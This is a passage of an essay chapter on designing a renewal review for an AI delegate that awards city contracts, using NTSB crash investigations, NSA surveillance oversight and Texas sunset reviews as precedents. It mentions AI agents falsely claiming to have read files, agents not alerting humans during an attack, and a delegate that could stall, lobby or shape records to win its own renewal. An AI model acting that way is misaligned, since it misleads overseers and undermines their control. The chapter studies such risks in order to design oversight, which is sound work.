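Readers who distrust one Anthropic model's opinion of another can ignore the review and still use the test results in the rest of the chapter. The label has limits, since outsiders cannot read the internal discussions and Anthropic does not say which sentences it changed in response, but readers know whose opinion they are reading and what the model was asked to do. They cannot ignore any effects of the debugging, because those would already be part of the scores.

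Fuller disclosure would help, but it might not be enough. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the judge knows who designed the investigation and why, but still cannot learn what a better one would have revealed. A panel can ignore a delegate's opinion of itself and decide from the records and tests. But if the delegate has shaped those too, someone else needs to repeat the important tests with tools the delegate has never changed.

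## What happened when human institutions heard the body under review?

Governments often let an organisation testify about its own work but leave the decision to someone else. Three American arrangements are similar enough to a renewal review to show the effects of such testimony in practice. One is used to investigate air accidents, another was used to renew a secret surveillance programme run by the National Security Agency (NSA), and the third is used to decide whether Texas state agencies should continue to exist.

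| Matter under review | Who testified | Who checked | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of an air accident | Manufacturer, airline, unions | Federal investigators and the other parties | A five-member board |
| NSA telephone records | Intelligence officials | Senators and an independent oversight board | A secret court every ninety days, and Congress every few years |
| A Texas state agency | The agency | Legislative staff | The legislature, advised by a commission |

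### Crash investigators and the companies they investigate

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year with some 400 employees, according to *The Party System* (NTSB, 2025). It cannot employ a specialist in every aircraft, so it makes the manufacturer, the airline and often the pilots' union "parties" to an investigation. Each party sends engineers or other technical staff, who work in groups led by an NTSB investigator. The NTSB does not admit lawyers or insurers.

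Every party representative signs the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which forbids withholding relevant information. Members must immediately report what they learn to the head of their group, and they need permission to share it with colleagues at their own company. They also sign the group's notes and can write objections beside passages they dispute.

The parties' access ends with the fact-finding, and NTSB staff analyse the facts and write the report without them. A party such as the manufacturer can testify and submit its own proposed findings, which the NTSB collects separately from the facts and places in a public file. It can watch the public meeting where the board settles the cause, but it cannot address the board there. The board's five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, decide by vote, as NTSB (2024) explains to companies preparing for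 an accident.

Congress also tried to reduce what the parties have at stake. It barred litigants from using the board's statement of probable cause in court, much as Parliament did with some verdicts in 1833. But lawyers can still use the facts in the report. Salon's *Crash course in ethics* (1999) cited an estimate that one crash that year could cost the companies involved $600 million.

### The study Boeing did not find

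On July 17, 1996, TWA flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators came to suspect the centre fuel tank, which sits above air-conditioning units that give off heat. Boeing, a party to the investigation, had assigned engineers to work full-time with the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

GAO's *Transportation Safety* (1999), a letter from the investigative office of Congress, describes two things Boeing told the NTSB early in the inquiry. Boeing officials said the temperature in the tank could not rise above a certain level. After the NTSB asked Boeing's commercial division to search its files, the division said Boeing had no data from tests of heat building up in the tank.

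Both statements were wrong. Tests by Boeing and the NTSB after the crash led Boeing to retreat from the first. The second lasted much longer. In 1980 Boeing's military division had studied overheating centre tanks in the E-4B, the Air Force version of the 747, and suggested precautions such as flying with that tank empty. A librarian at a Boeing facility in Oklahoma found the study in December 1997 while clearing out old material, and Boeing gave it to the Air Force, which owned it. The NTSB first heard of the study at an Air Force meeting in March 1999, asked for a copy and received only a summary. It got the full text that June, after a Senate subcommittee intervened.

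Boeing's commercial division admitted to GAO that it should have found the study in 1996, and blamed the incomplete search on human error. Salon wrote that Boeing had "withheld" the study. Boeing (1999) announced that GAO had found the opposite, and quoted Senator Charles Grassley, who had requested the inquiry, as saying that there was no evidence of a conspiracy. GAO's letter is more cautious than either version. In it, GAO reported that officials knew of nobody who had held the study back on purpose, but did not say whether they were right.

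An honest failure to search and a deliberate omission produce the same answer, "we have nothing on that," so the distinction matters less to a renewal panel than it may seem. When the delegate says it has no record of complaints about a contractor, the panel should ask which files it searched and have somebody else repeat the search. In experiments by Smyth and colleagues, AI agents claimed to have read every file when they had not. Agents that do this would give the same answer as Boeing quite often.

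The study's absence probably delayed the investigation more than it changed the finding. The NTSB had recommended action on hot fuel tanks by December 1996, before anyone rediscovered the study. Its finding on probable cause, reprinted in NTSB (2022), was that fuel vapour in the tank had exploded, most likely because of a short circuit outside the tank. Despite what Boeing had first told it, the board listed the 747's design as a contributing factor, because the design had heat sources under the tank and no means of limiting the heat that reached it.

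The delay may have done harm, though. NTSB investigators told Grassley's aides that the study could have led them straight to the fuel tanks, but they had instead spent months looking for signs of a bomb or missile, according to CBS News' *Flight 800 Paper Trail*. NTSB officials also told GAO that the study might have helped them in 1990, when the centre tank of a Boeing 737 exploded in Manila, and that safety recommendations might then have come sooner. Boeing replied that the E-4B had four air-conditioning units to the 747's three, often ran them for long periods on the ground and burned a different fuel. Those differences limit what the study could have proved, but Boeing conceded to GAO that the study would have given the NTSB some initial data.

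### Do rival parties keep each other honest?

Norman Mineta, who had chaired the congressional subcommittee overseeing the NTSB, told Salon that he could not recall a party ever withholding information. He thought the system worked because everybody in it had a conflict of interest. An airline would prefer the cause to be a design fault and a manufacturer would prefer poor maintenance, but each has to convince the other's engineers. This is the economists' case for opposed partisans, except that the parties share one set of evidence from the start.

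The defence fails when the parties' interests coincide. In 1991 a United Airlines 737 crashed in Colorado Springs, killing 25 people, and suspicion fell on the rudder. Salon reports that key parts disappeared for months while Boeing and United were examining the rudder system, then turned up at a United facility. The NTSB accepted this as an honest mistake. Later, Boeing and United found another 737 with a rudder problem and ran their own tests before telling the NTSB, which publicly rebuked them. Neither company had a reason to expose the other, since a faulty rudder would hurt both.

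The NTSB does not admit victims' families or their representatives as parties. Terry O'Reilly, a lawyer for some of the families and pilots in the TWA case, wanted experts hired by families to take part and said such experts had found evidence the parties missed. Cynthia Lebow, who was then leading a study of the NTSB for the research organisation RAND, replied that families have no technical expertise of their own and that lawyers would rush to sign up clients. Her objection about expertise is weaker for a losing bidder in the city's review, who knows the trade and can read an invoice.

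Cooperation sometimes produced evidence against the witness. Boeing's own tests eventually revealed that the 737's rudder could jam. The company took the result to the NTSB, and the redesign and refit cost well over $100 million. Jim Hall, the NTSB's chairman, cited this as proof that the system worked. Douglas Herlihy had led groups of party representatives as an NTSB investigator. When Salon asked him whether party members had ever delayed, shaded or misled, he answered, "All the time." Neither man based his view on a count of cases, and a manager who trusts the parties would be slow to notice when they deceived him.

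RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000) concluded that the party system works well in most circumstances, although its inherent conflicts of interest may threaten, or appear to threaten, the integrity of an investigation. It accepted the main argument for the system, that nobody else can supply what a manufacturer knows about its design or an airline about its operations. But it also found that the NTSB relied on the parties partly because its own staff lacked training and equipment. RAND's main remedy, as described in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* (2007), was to bring experts from government laboratories and universities into the investigation itself. In 2007, such experts still mostly played a supporting role.

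The expertise defence therefore covers less than its supporters claim. Probably only Boeing and the Air Force, which had commissioned the 1980 study, knew that it existed, so the NTSB depended on one of them to produce it. But any competent laboratory with access to the aircraft can measure the temperature in a fuel tank. Similarly, a city needs its delegate's help to learn what the delegate noticed about a late contractor, but it can hire an engineer to find out whether the asphalt is too thin.

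Parties may also lobby the judges directly. After American Airlines flight 587 lost its tail fin over New York in 2001, both the airline and Airbus, the manufacturer, lobbied board members heavily over the wording of the final report, according to the board's former chairman, Ellen Engleman Conners. She said the lobbying had delayed the investigation but had not changed any outcome. But the board split over the order in which its staff had recommended listing the causes. With two members dissenting, it voted to put more emphasis on the design of the rudder controls and less on American's pilot training. The Congressional Research Service notes that the change may have been innocent, since the new order matched the report's new safety recommendations, but warns that the public could still suspect lobbying, the same kind of suspicion that decided *Sussex Justices*.

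The NTSB can penalize parties that break its rules, as it did in two known cases. ISHN's *Pilots association is kicked out of NTSB's plane crash investigation* reports that UPS and its pilots' union had each published their own analysis of a crash before the board met. The NTSB's acting chairman said that this put the other parties at a disadvantage and made them less willing to take part. In 2024, after a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 in flight, Boeing likewise released investigative information and its own interpretation of it. AVweb's *NTSB Sanctions Boeing For 'Blatantly' Violating Terms Of Agreement* reports that Boeing remained a party but lost access to investigative information and the right to question others at the hearing. Both penalties were for public statements, which the NTSB could see for itself. A party that hides a document runs less risk, because the NTSB must first learn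 that the document exists.

### The NSA's telephone records

From 2006, the NSA collected records of a large share of the telephone calls made in the United States under court orders based on Section 215 of the Patriot Act. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, heard only from the government. It renewed the order about every ninety days, according to the summary quoted in *PCLOB on NSA metadata collection* (barnoldlaw, 2014).

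The government was therefore the only witness in the renewal reviews, and no one argued against it. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been comparing incoming records with a list of 17,835 telephone numbers, of which only 1,935 had met the court's standard of suspicion. The judges had been renewing the order for more than two and a half years based on an inaccurate description. They learned of the error because the government reported it. They imposed stricter controls for several months, then let the programme continue.

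In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, and then, "not wittingly." Wyden sat on the intelligence committee and knew the answer was false, but he could not correct it publicly because the facts were secret. The public found out in June, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked one of the court's orders to the press. Clapper later called his answer erroneous.

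After the leak, officials defended the programme by citing its results. General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, said that surveillance had helped to disrupt terrorist activity in 54 cases. The number covered both the telephone records programme and one that collected the communications of foreigners abroad. Alexander classed only 42 of the cases as plots, and most of the others involved support for terrorists, such as sending money. On July 24, Mike Rogers, the chairman of the House intelligence committee, left out this distinction when he told the House that the two programmes had stopped attacks 54 times. The House then voted 217 to 205 against cutting off money for the telephone programme. Nobody can show that the claim decided the vote, but the result would have been reversed if seven members had changed sides.

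A week later Senator Patrick Leahy, who had read the classified list of cases, questioned officials before the Senate Judiciary Committee. He said the list did not show that the telephone records had stopped dozens of plots, or even several. John Inglis, the NSA's deputy director, testified that 13 of the 54 cases had a connection to the United States and that the telephone records had contributed to 12 of those. When asked how many would have gone undetected without the records, he could point to one that came close, the case of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent about $8,500 to a Somali militant group. In October Alexander publicly agreed with Leahy that not all 54 cases were plots and that only 13 had a connection to the United States.

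The figure shrank because Leahy asked what each case was, where it happened, which programme had contributed and whether the contribution had mattered. Nobody had to prove that a case was invented. A city could ask the same questions of a delegate that claimed to have prevented 54 late repairs. Some of those repairs might never have been in danger of running late, and an inspector might already have put others back on schedule.

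Thirteen senators had meanwhile asked the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to investigate and publish an unclassified report, according to Free Government Information. *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014) describes the board, which Medine chaired, as an independent executive-branch agency meant to balance counterterrorism against privacy and civil liberties. Its members were cleared to see secret material and examined the government's success stories one by one. In its report of January 23, 2014, the board said it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the telephone records made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. It thought the FBI might well have found Moalin without them.

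The board still depended on the NSA for its examples, normally a serious weakness, but this hardly mattered because an agency defending a programme has every reason to put forward its best cases. When those failed, the board could infer that the rest were no stronger. A renewal panel with little time could likewise ask the delegate for its five greatest successes and check only those. This would test claims of benefit but reveal nothing about harm, because a witness does not volunteer its worst cases.

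EPIC's *Oversight Board Calls for End of NSA Telephone Records Program* (2014) reports that all five board members agreed the programme had not proven useful in identifying unknown terrorists or plots. A majority found that Section 215 did not authorise it, and the board recommended ending it. The two who dissented from that recommendation thought the majority had defined success too narrowly, because records showing that a suspect has no contacts in the United States can save investigators time even if they never lead to an arrest. That objection is fair, but it was harder to test than the claim about plots because nobody had counted the hours saved.

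The report did not stop the programme. The Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on it that February, recorded in *The Report of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2014), but the secret court kept renewing the order for more than a year. Section 215 was due to expire on June 1, 2015, which forced Congress to decide whether to renew it. In May a federal appeals court ruled that the section had never authorised bulk collection, and on June 2, a day after it lapsed, Congress passed the USA Freedom Act. From then on, the telephone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court's approval to search them for particular numbers. The act also let the secret court appoint outside lawyers to argue before it in important cases.

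The board's report contributed to the law, as did the leak, the appeals court and the deadline. The questioning and the report removed the strongest argument for leaving the programme alone.

### Sunset reviews in Texas

Under a 1977 Texas law, most state agencies have an expiry date, usually twelve years away, and close unless the legislature votes to continue them. As part of the review before that date, each agency writes a self-evaluation covering its purpose, its results and the problems it thinks the legislature should solve. It must also list the interest groups and other agencies that deal with it.

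The staff of the Sunset Advisory Commission then spend months checking the agency's account. They interview its employees and the people it regulates, study its data and publish their own report, to which the agency can reply in writing. The commission, made up of five senators, five representatives and two members of the public, holds a hearing where the agency and anyone else may testify. It then votes on what to recommend to the full legislature, which makes the decision.

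The requirement to list outside groups is a simple safeguard that a city could copy. An agency that lists only its supporters risks being caught, since the staff can compare the list with the people who have complained. The city could require a delegate to name every bidder and school that had disputed one of its decisions, and the panel could check the names against the city's correspondence.

In more than 500 reviews, the legislature has abolished about 40 agencies outright and merged roughly 50 others or moved their work elsewhere, so fewer than one review in five has eliminated an agency. This might be because most agencies do useful work or because they are good at defending themselves. The count doesn't show which, and Brougham's county court figures had the same weakness. The count also leaves out the most common result, in which an agency survives with changes to its powers or management.

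Individual cases offer better evidence of influence, and they suggest that it comes late in the process, when the legislature acts on the recommendations. The Railroad Commission of Texas regulates oil and gas and has had no role in railways since 2005. In three reviews between 2010 and 2017, the sunset staff recommended renaming it to describe its work, but the legislature never did. In 2019 the Sunset Advisory Commission and its staff wanted to fold the state's board of plumbing examiners into a larger licensing agency. The House voted the bill down, which left the board due to close. Plumbers protested, the governor used emergency powers to keep the board open, and in 2021 the legislature kept it as a separate agency.

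In both cases the staff reached an independent view and elected politicians declined to follow it. The pressure seems to have come more from the industries than from anything the agencies wrote about themselves. The effect of the self-evaluations can't be measured, because every Texas agency under review has to write one and there are no reviews without them for comparison. A city should expect the same problem if contractors have grown comfortable with its delegate, since they might lobby the council to keep it however careful the panel had been.

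### What exposed the false claims

Some false statements in these cases were exposed within months and others lasted for years, depending more on whether outsiders could check them than on the questioner's skill. The NTSB could test Boeing's claim about temperature by heating a tank and measuring it, and a senator could check the claim of 54 successes by reading the list that came with it. But the NTSB could not easily test Boeing's statement that it had no heating data, and the court and the public could not test the NSA's description of its list of numbers or Clapper's denial. A librarian's tidying, a confession by the government and a leak exposed those statements.

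The NTSB could have subpoenaed all of Boeing's heating studies, although Salon reported that it rarely issued subpoenas and preferred to rely on trust. Even a subpoena might have failed in 1996 if the same employees had run the same incomplete search. A right to search Boeing's files directly would have been more useful.

A city could have better access to an AI delegate's records than the NTSB had to Boeing's. The delegate's work can all pass through logs that the city holds, and a second system can search two years of them in an afternoon. The city wouldn't have to rely on a forgotten copy turning up, as a copy of Boeing's study did in an Oklahoma library. If the delegate or its developer holds the logs, the city loses this advantage and may be worse off than it would be with a company. Boeing's study survived because many people had handled it over the years, but a record that only one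 system ever kept can disappear without leaving a copy.

The delegate also has no staff who might expose it. Large organisations employ people with their own consciences, careers and quarrels, and the public learned from one of them about the telephone programme and that Clapper's answer had been false. Copies of a delegate share the same training, so they are less likely to expose one another. In the attack on Hugging Face, none of the agents that considered alerting a human did so. A city would therefore need people who work alongside the delegate, such as inspectors and school caretakers, and who can report to the panel without going through it.

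Finally, Boeing and American Airlines expected to meet the NTSB again after the next accident, and could lose privileges that their engineers valued. They also faced rivals who understood aircraft. A delegate at its first review has no future reviews to expect, no privileges to lose and no knowledgeable rivals unless the city arranges them. Airlines and manufacturers, Mineta's equal and opposite forces, were already disputing who should pay before the NTSB invited them in. A delegate that has spent two years awarding contracts alone has no such opponent.

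## What rules would limit the delegate's influence on renewal?

A city can use ordinary procedural rules to block most of the ways the delegate could influence its own renewal, but it has to adopt several of them before the delegate awards its first contract. Legislatures and courts already apply versions of most of these rules to people, companies and agencies. Researchers have tested a few in experiments, usually on simpler decisions. No city appears to have tried the whole set on an AI delegate, so the combined procedure is a proposal.

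| Rule | Influence it blocks | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria fixed before the term | Choosing a flattering measure afterwards | In use in Texas, effect unmeasured |
| Record and tests in other hands | Slanted records and easy tests | Theory and past failures, otherwise a proposal |
| Authority lapses unless the panel renews it | Winning through delay or doubt | In use in Texas, mixed results |
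| Provisional view before hearing the delegate | Framing the question first | Partly tested on staff appraisals, otherwise a proposal |
| Funded rival with equal access | Being the only one who knows the files | Tested on AI debaters, mixed results |
| No private contact with the panel | Lobbying | American law since 1976, effect unmeasured |
| Reasons that stand without the delegate's unsupported word | Persuasion without proof | Related court rule, disputed, otherwise a proposal |

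### Before the first contract

The city first writes down what counts as success, for example 90% of repairs on time and prices within 5% of an engineer's estimate. This stops the delegate from choosing the measure it did best on after the results are known.

Texas sets its review criteria by statute. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) lists sixteen questions for every agency under review, including whether it handles complaints promptly and whether it performs duties that no law authorises. One question covers whether the agency uses AI, how it oversees that use and how the AI affects its mission. For regulatory agencies, reviewers also ask whether the performance measures suit the agency's goals.

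The city needs that last question too, because two years is long enough to expose a bad measure. If contractors met every deadline by laying thin asphalt, the panel should correct the measure for the next term. Changing it for the current term would let the delegate or its opponents choose a measure after seeing the results. The city can also reserve the power to refuse renewal when verifiable evidence shows serious harm outside the list, so that it doesn't have to renew a delegate that met the targets by ruining the roads.

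The contract should also assign the burden of proof, which determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Section 556 of the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* generally places the burden on whoever proposes an order. The Act governs how US federal agencies decide cases and does not bind cities, but it is a useful model. In the city, the developer would bear the burden because it is asking for another term, and the mandate would end if the panel could not tell whether the delegate is fit.

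### Authority that ends by default

Under automatic expiry, the mandate ends when the term does unless the panel has voted to renew it, so the delegate gains nothing from deadlock. Dismissing the delegate mid-term calls for more protection than letting its mandate expire. Section 558 of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, normally requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice of the facts against it and a chance to comply before withdrawing the licence.

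In one recent expiry in Texas, an agency lost its authority but its work continued, much as a city would hope. Reviewers found that the Texas Lottery Commission was often passive in critical functions, and in 2025 the legislature passed neither of two bills to continue it. The agency closed that September, but a separate act moved the lottery to the state's licensing department and gave the lottery programme its own expiry date in 2029.

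The plumbing board's narrow escape in 2019 is less encouraging. According to the Sunset Advisory Commission, each house passed a bill to continue regulating plumbing, but they could not reconcile the two versions before the session ended. The plumbing law was due to expire along with the board. The Texas Tribune's *Texas plumbing board and laws abolished after legislative strife* (2019) reports that lawmakers pass a "sunset safety net bill" every session to keep a long list of agencies going, but that year's bill did not save the board.

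The governor kept the board open by using an emergency power to suspend rules that would hinder the response to a disaster. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Takes Action To Extend Texas State Board Of Plumbing Examiners* justified this by citing the rebuilding still needed nearly two years after Hurricane Harvey. Automatic expiry can threaten work that everybody wants, while routine extensions and emergency powers can make the deadline easy to ignore.

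Under section 558, a federal licence for a continuing activity does not expire while the agency considers a timely application to renew it. The general rule for nuclear licences, in the eCFR's *Effect of timely renewal application*, requires only that the holder apply at least 30 days before expiry. These rules avoid interruptions, but they also let the holder keep the licence for as long as the decision takes. Under a similar rule, a delegate could prolong its own authority by answering the panel's questions slowly.

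The city's contract should specify whether a pending review extends the mandate. A 1957 Supreme Court case (FindLaw) arose because two statutes conflicted on this point. One limited temporary shipping authority to 180 days, and the other kept licences in force while an application was pending.

To protect vital work without rewarding delay, the city could require a decision by the end of month 22, leaving two months for a handover. If the panel missed that deadline, the mandate would shrink at the end of month 24 to emergency repairs below a fixed price. An engineer would have to approve each repair, and the delegate's authority to make them would end after 60 days. In Texas, an abolished agency keeps full authority for a year while it winds up, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *What does “Sunset” mean?* A year would be too long for a delegate that had misdirected money.

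Somebody else must also be able to do the delegate's work. City officials could award a small share of the contracts throughout the term, so that they stay in practice and the panel has results to compare with the delegate's. This costs money, but without it the panel may have to renew a bad delegate because nobody can replace it.

### Keeping the witness away from the judging

During the term, the city's auditor stores every bid, message and payment as it arrives. The delegate can read these files but cannot change them. The auditor also designs the tests and chooses when to run them.

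Lawyers call this division separation of functions. Section 554 of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, prevents an employee who investigates or prosecutes a case from taking part in the decision or advising on it, "except as witness or counsel in public proceedings." That exception describes the delegate's proper position. The section also bars investigators from supervising the official who presides over the hearing, and the auditor likewise should not manage the panel.

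The statute makes exceptions for initial licences and for the heads of agencies. The first exception does not mention renewals, perhaps because a new applicant has no past conduct under the licence to investigate. The city should leave out the second, because it would let the official who bought the delegate and directed its work decide whether to keep it.

Other federal rules disqualify a witness from judging even if the witness has no stake. The Department of Education's rule in the eCFR, *Authority and responsibility of an Administrative Law Judge*, disqualifies any hearing judge who "is or has been a material witness" in the case. *Disqualification of justice, judge, or magistrate judge* also excludes judges in federal courts who have personal knowledge of disputed facts. A delegate would therefore have to stay off the panel even if its developer could prove it did not care about renewal,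 because it would be weighing its own testimony. The same reasoning excludes the engineer who inspected the roads and will testify about them.

### A first view without the delegate

The city draws the panel in month 18. For two months its members study the record, the auditor's test results and any complaints. Each member then writes findings on every criterion and an estimate of the chance that the delegate is fit. They read or hear what the delegate has prepared for the review only after they have written both.

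American procedure comes close to this. Section 557 of the *Administrative Procedure Act* (Office of the Federal Register) lets parties object to an agency's tentative decision and requires the record to show the ruling on each objection. Texas reviewers publish their report before the agency responds at a hearing. But federal agencies normally hear the parties' evidence before reaching a tentative decision, and Texas reviewers start with the agency's self-evaluation. The case for making the delegate wait longer comes mainly from the appraisal experiments, in which people who saw a flattering self-rating judged poor work more leniently.

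Having members write down their views before the hearing also helps the city see what the testimony changed. If a member moves from 0.45 to 0.60 after the hearing, they should be able to name the new fact responsible, such as a message proving that the delegate reported the leaking roof. If there is no such fact, the delegate may have persuaded the member to support it more than its performance justified.

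The delegate should see the provisional findings so that it can correct them, but not the members' individual estimates. If it saw those, it could aim its arguments at whoever was closest to changing sides. Members may still defend a conclusion because they have written it down. Keeping these first conclusions private until the decision might make them easier to change, but that is untested in a renewal review.

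### The rival and the rule against private contact

The rival expert receives the complete files on the same day as the panel, and the city pays for it to study them. Section 556 entitles parties to submit rebuttal evidence and to cross-examine as far as necessary for "a full and true disclosure of the facts", but does not provide funding for either. A losing bidder could rarely afford to examine two years of awards. The rival must also meet the requirements for an independent expert, since equal access achieves little if the rival favours the delegate.

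Until the panel has decided, nobody with a stake may discuss the case privately with its members. Congress imposed a similar ban on federal agencies through the Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976, as Judge Edwards noted in an appeals court opinion. Under that ban, decision makers may not start such a conversation either. Officials who receive a private message must put it on the public record along with any reply. The agency can also require the party responsible for the message to show why it should not lose the case because of it.

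The federal ban on private contact covers interested persons outside the agency, but the delegate works inside the city's own systems. A panel member who asks it for last year's asphalt prices may make such contact without meaning to. The city should cut the delegate off from members' accounts during the review and make sure none of their AI assistants is a copy of it.

The federal ban starts no later than when a hearing is announced, and earlier for anyone who already knows the announcement is coming. A delegate with a fixed term knows from its first day that a review is coming, so by the same reasoning the ban should last the whole term. Drawing the panel by lot in month 18 makes such a long ban easier to enforce, because until then the delegate cannot know whom to influence.

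Members may remember two years of favorable monthly reports from the delegate. Section 556 deals with this by making the transcript, exhibits and filed papers the only basis for a decision. A member who wants to rely on an old report has to put it in the record, where the rival can challenge it.

### Reasons that survive without the delegate's word

Section 557 requires an agency to give findings and reasons on every material issue. The city would add a stricter test. Before the panel votes to renew, its clerk would cross out every favourable fact in the draft reasons that is supported only by the delegate's own statements. If the remaining facts did not justify renewal, the mandate would end.

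Corroboration has to come from a source that the delegate does not control and that does not share its interest in renewal. The bank's payment list qualifies, but the delegate's notes and the developer's assurances do not. The panel can still use the delegate's admissions of failure, but it has to check them first because models sometimes confess to things they did not do.

American courts have argued over a related requirement, the residuum rule, which has a court set aside an agency's finding unless some of the supporting evidence would be admissible in a jury trial. A New Mexico case on NMOneSource shows the problem the rule addresses. A commission had denied unemployment benefits to a worker named Trujillo for misconduct, relying on a witness's hearsay. Trujillo disputed the hearsay, and the tribunal could not check the impressions of the council members involved because nobody had called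 them to testify.

Other courts have allowed more flexibility. The Social Security Administration's *SSR 71-53c* (1971) describes a Supreme Court decision that an examining doctor's written report could be substantial evidence despite a hearsay objection. In a school board case on vLex, an appeals court criticised the residuum rule for considering the legal category of evidence but ignoring its reliability. That criticism has less force against the city's test, which depends on who made the statement and what they stood to gain. An examining doctor seldom has much at stake in a single claim.

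Strict discounting can still lose true information. Suppose the panel initially puts the chance that the delegate is fit at 30% and needs 50% to renew. The road inspections produce results twice as likely from a fit delegate as from an unfit one, which raises the chance to 46%. The delegate then explains convincingly why it passed over several cheaper bids, but nobody can confirm the explanation.

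If fit delegates are one and a half times as likely as unfit ones to explain themselves this well, the chance that this delegate is fit is 56%, and the city's test makes the panel refuse a delegate it should keep. If each kind of mistake costs $10 million, refusing costs the city $1.25 million more on average than renewing. But if unfit delegates are equally convincing, the chance is still 46%, and a panel that believed the explanation and renewed would lose about $770,000 more on average than if it had refused.

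A panel will rarely know which of these cases it faces, and fluent models make the second more likely. Often it can avoid the choice by running a check, such as repeating the awards with the disputed features of the bids changed. The test also gives the developer a reason to prepare during the term. If the delegate's word will not be enough at the review, the developer will want it to have an engineer confirm doubtful judgments as it makes them.

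### Other people with a stake

The developer wants its fees and a satisfied customer to show other cities, and its competitors want the contract. The officials who chose the delegate would have to explain a decision not to renew it, while those whose work the delegate took over might get that work back. Contractors who did well under the delegate may fear a change, and losing bidders would welcome one. All of these parties should be able to testify after declaring their interest, but none should sit on the panel.

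The burden of proof gives competitors an advantage, since they need only create doubt. The panel should disregard uncorroborated accusations as well as uncorroborated praise, because otherwise a competitor could end the mandate by spreading a rumour.

People who depend on the delegate for their next job may be afraid to criticise it. In Texas, anyone can comment confidentially before the reviewers publish their report, and the reviewers do not forward these comments to the agency or to the commission's members. Later comments are generally public. The city's auditor could accept private tips but give the panel only what the auditor has verified, so that the delegate can answer all the evidence the panel sees.

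### Vermeule's objection

Some lawyers think the ban on judging one's own case is overstated. Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, calls it a half-truth that American government routinely ignores. Members of Congress vote on their own pay, and federal judges hear lawsuits about judges' salaries. Many agencies decide cases they investigated and brought themselves. Vermeule argues that pointing out a conflict of interest is never enough, because removing it may be impossible or do more harm than good.

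Rules that exclude people with a stake in a decision can also exclude expertise, since the people who know most about a subject often have a stake in it. In *Withrow v. Larkin*, the Supreme Court allowed a Wisconsin medical board to both investigate and judge doctors. The Court thought that forbidding such combinations of roles would disable too many procedures that a complex government needs.

A panel that hears the delegate as a witness can still use much of its expertise. Testimony cannot convey knowledge that an expert is unable to put into words, which is one reason Vermeule gives for letting legislators draw electoral districts. This limit may matter less for an AI delegate, which usually knows its past work only from the files, than for a veteran official. If the delegate cannot explain its judgment, the panel can also study that judgment by giving the delegate new bids and seeing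 what it chooses.

Vermeule's other main argument is that there may be no neutral judge. Politicians who create an independent commission can choose its members and remove those they dislike. In 2011 Arizona's governor and state senate dismissed the chair of an independent districting commission, whom the governor accused of favouring Democrats. A city council that has publicly praised its delegate might choose a panel that also favours the delegate.

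This shows that a panel may not be neutral, but it does not make the delegate an acceptable judge. Vermeule recommends comparing the biases of the available decision makers. An auditor drawn by lot from another city would usually have much less at stake than the delegate. When a panel member is accused of bias, the city should also have someone else rule on the complaint, although federal judges often rule on such complaints about themselves.

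If the city cannot find a neutral enough panel, it can use what Vermeule calls substitute protections. For example, the American constitution lets each house of Congress expel its own members, but only by a two-thirds vote. Requiring a similar majority for renewal would make it harder for a few friends of the delegate to get it renewed. It would also let a few opponents block the renewal of a good delegate. Gouverneur Morris raised a similar concern in 1787, when he warned that a small faction could protect a legislator who deserved expulsion.

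Vermeule also weighs independence against impartiality. Alexander Hamilton told the constitutional convention, "Those who pay are the masters of those who are paid." An official who controlled renewal could press the delegate to favour a friend's firm. The city can reduce that danger without letting the delegate judge itself, by keeping such officials off the panel and preventing them from changing the criteria mid-term.

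Vermeule also warns that each extra precaution tends to add less protection at a higher cost. In the early rounds of local tennis tournaments, for example, players call their own lines because referees are expensive. A city whose delegate buys only park benches could reasonably skip the rival and rely on a random audit, but authority over every road and school roof justifies many more precautions.

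### When the panel cannot follow the evidence

A panel far less able than the delegate could follow every rule and still not understand the dispute. The auditor can test for this beforehand with 20 mock reviews, half involving a delegate with a serious fault. If the panel renewed nine of the ten sound delegates and eight of the ten faulty ones, it would barely be distinguishing between them. The city would then need to train or replace the members, or give them an expert to explain the evidence better.

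If that failed, the burden of proof would still allow a partial renewal. The panel could extend the delegate's authority over road resurfacing, where an engineer can drill into the asphalt and measure it, but not over ten-year maintenance plans that only the delegate claimed to understand. The city would then lose any good plans that nobody else could assess, and this loss could grow as delegates became more capable.
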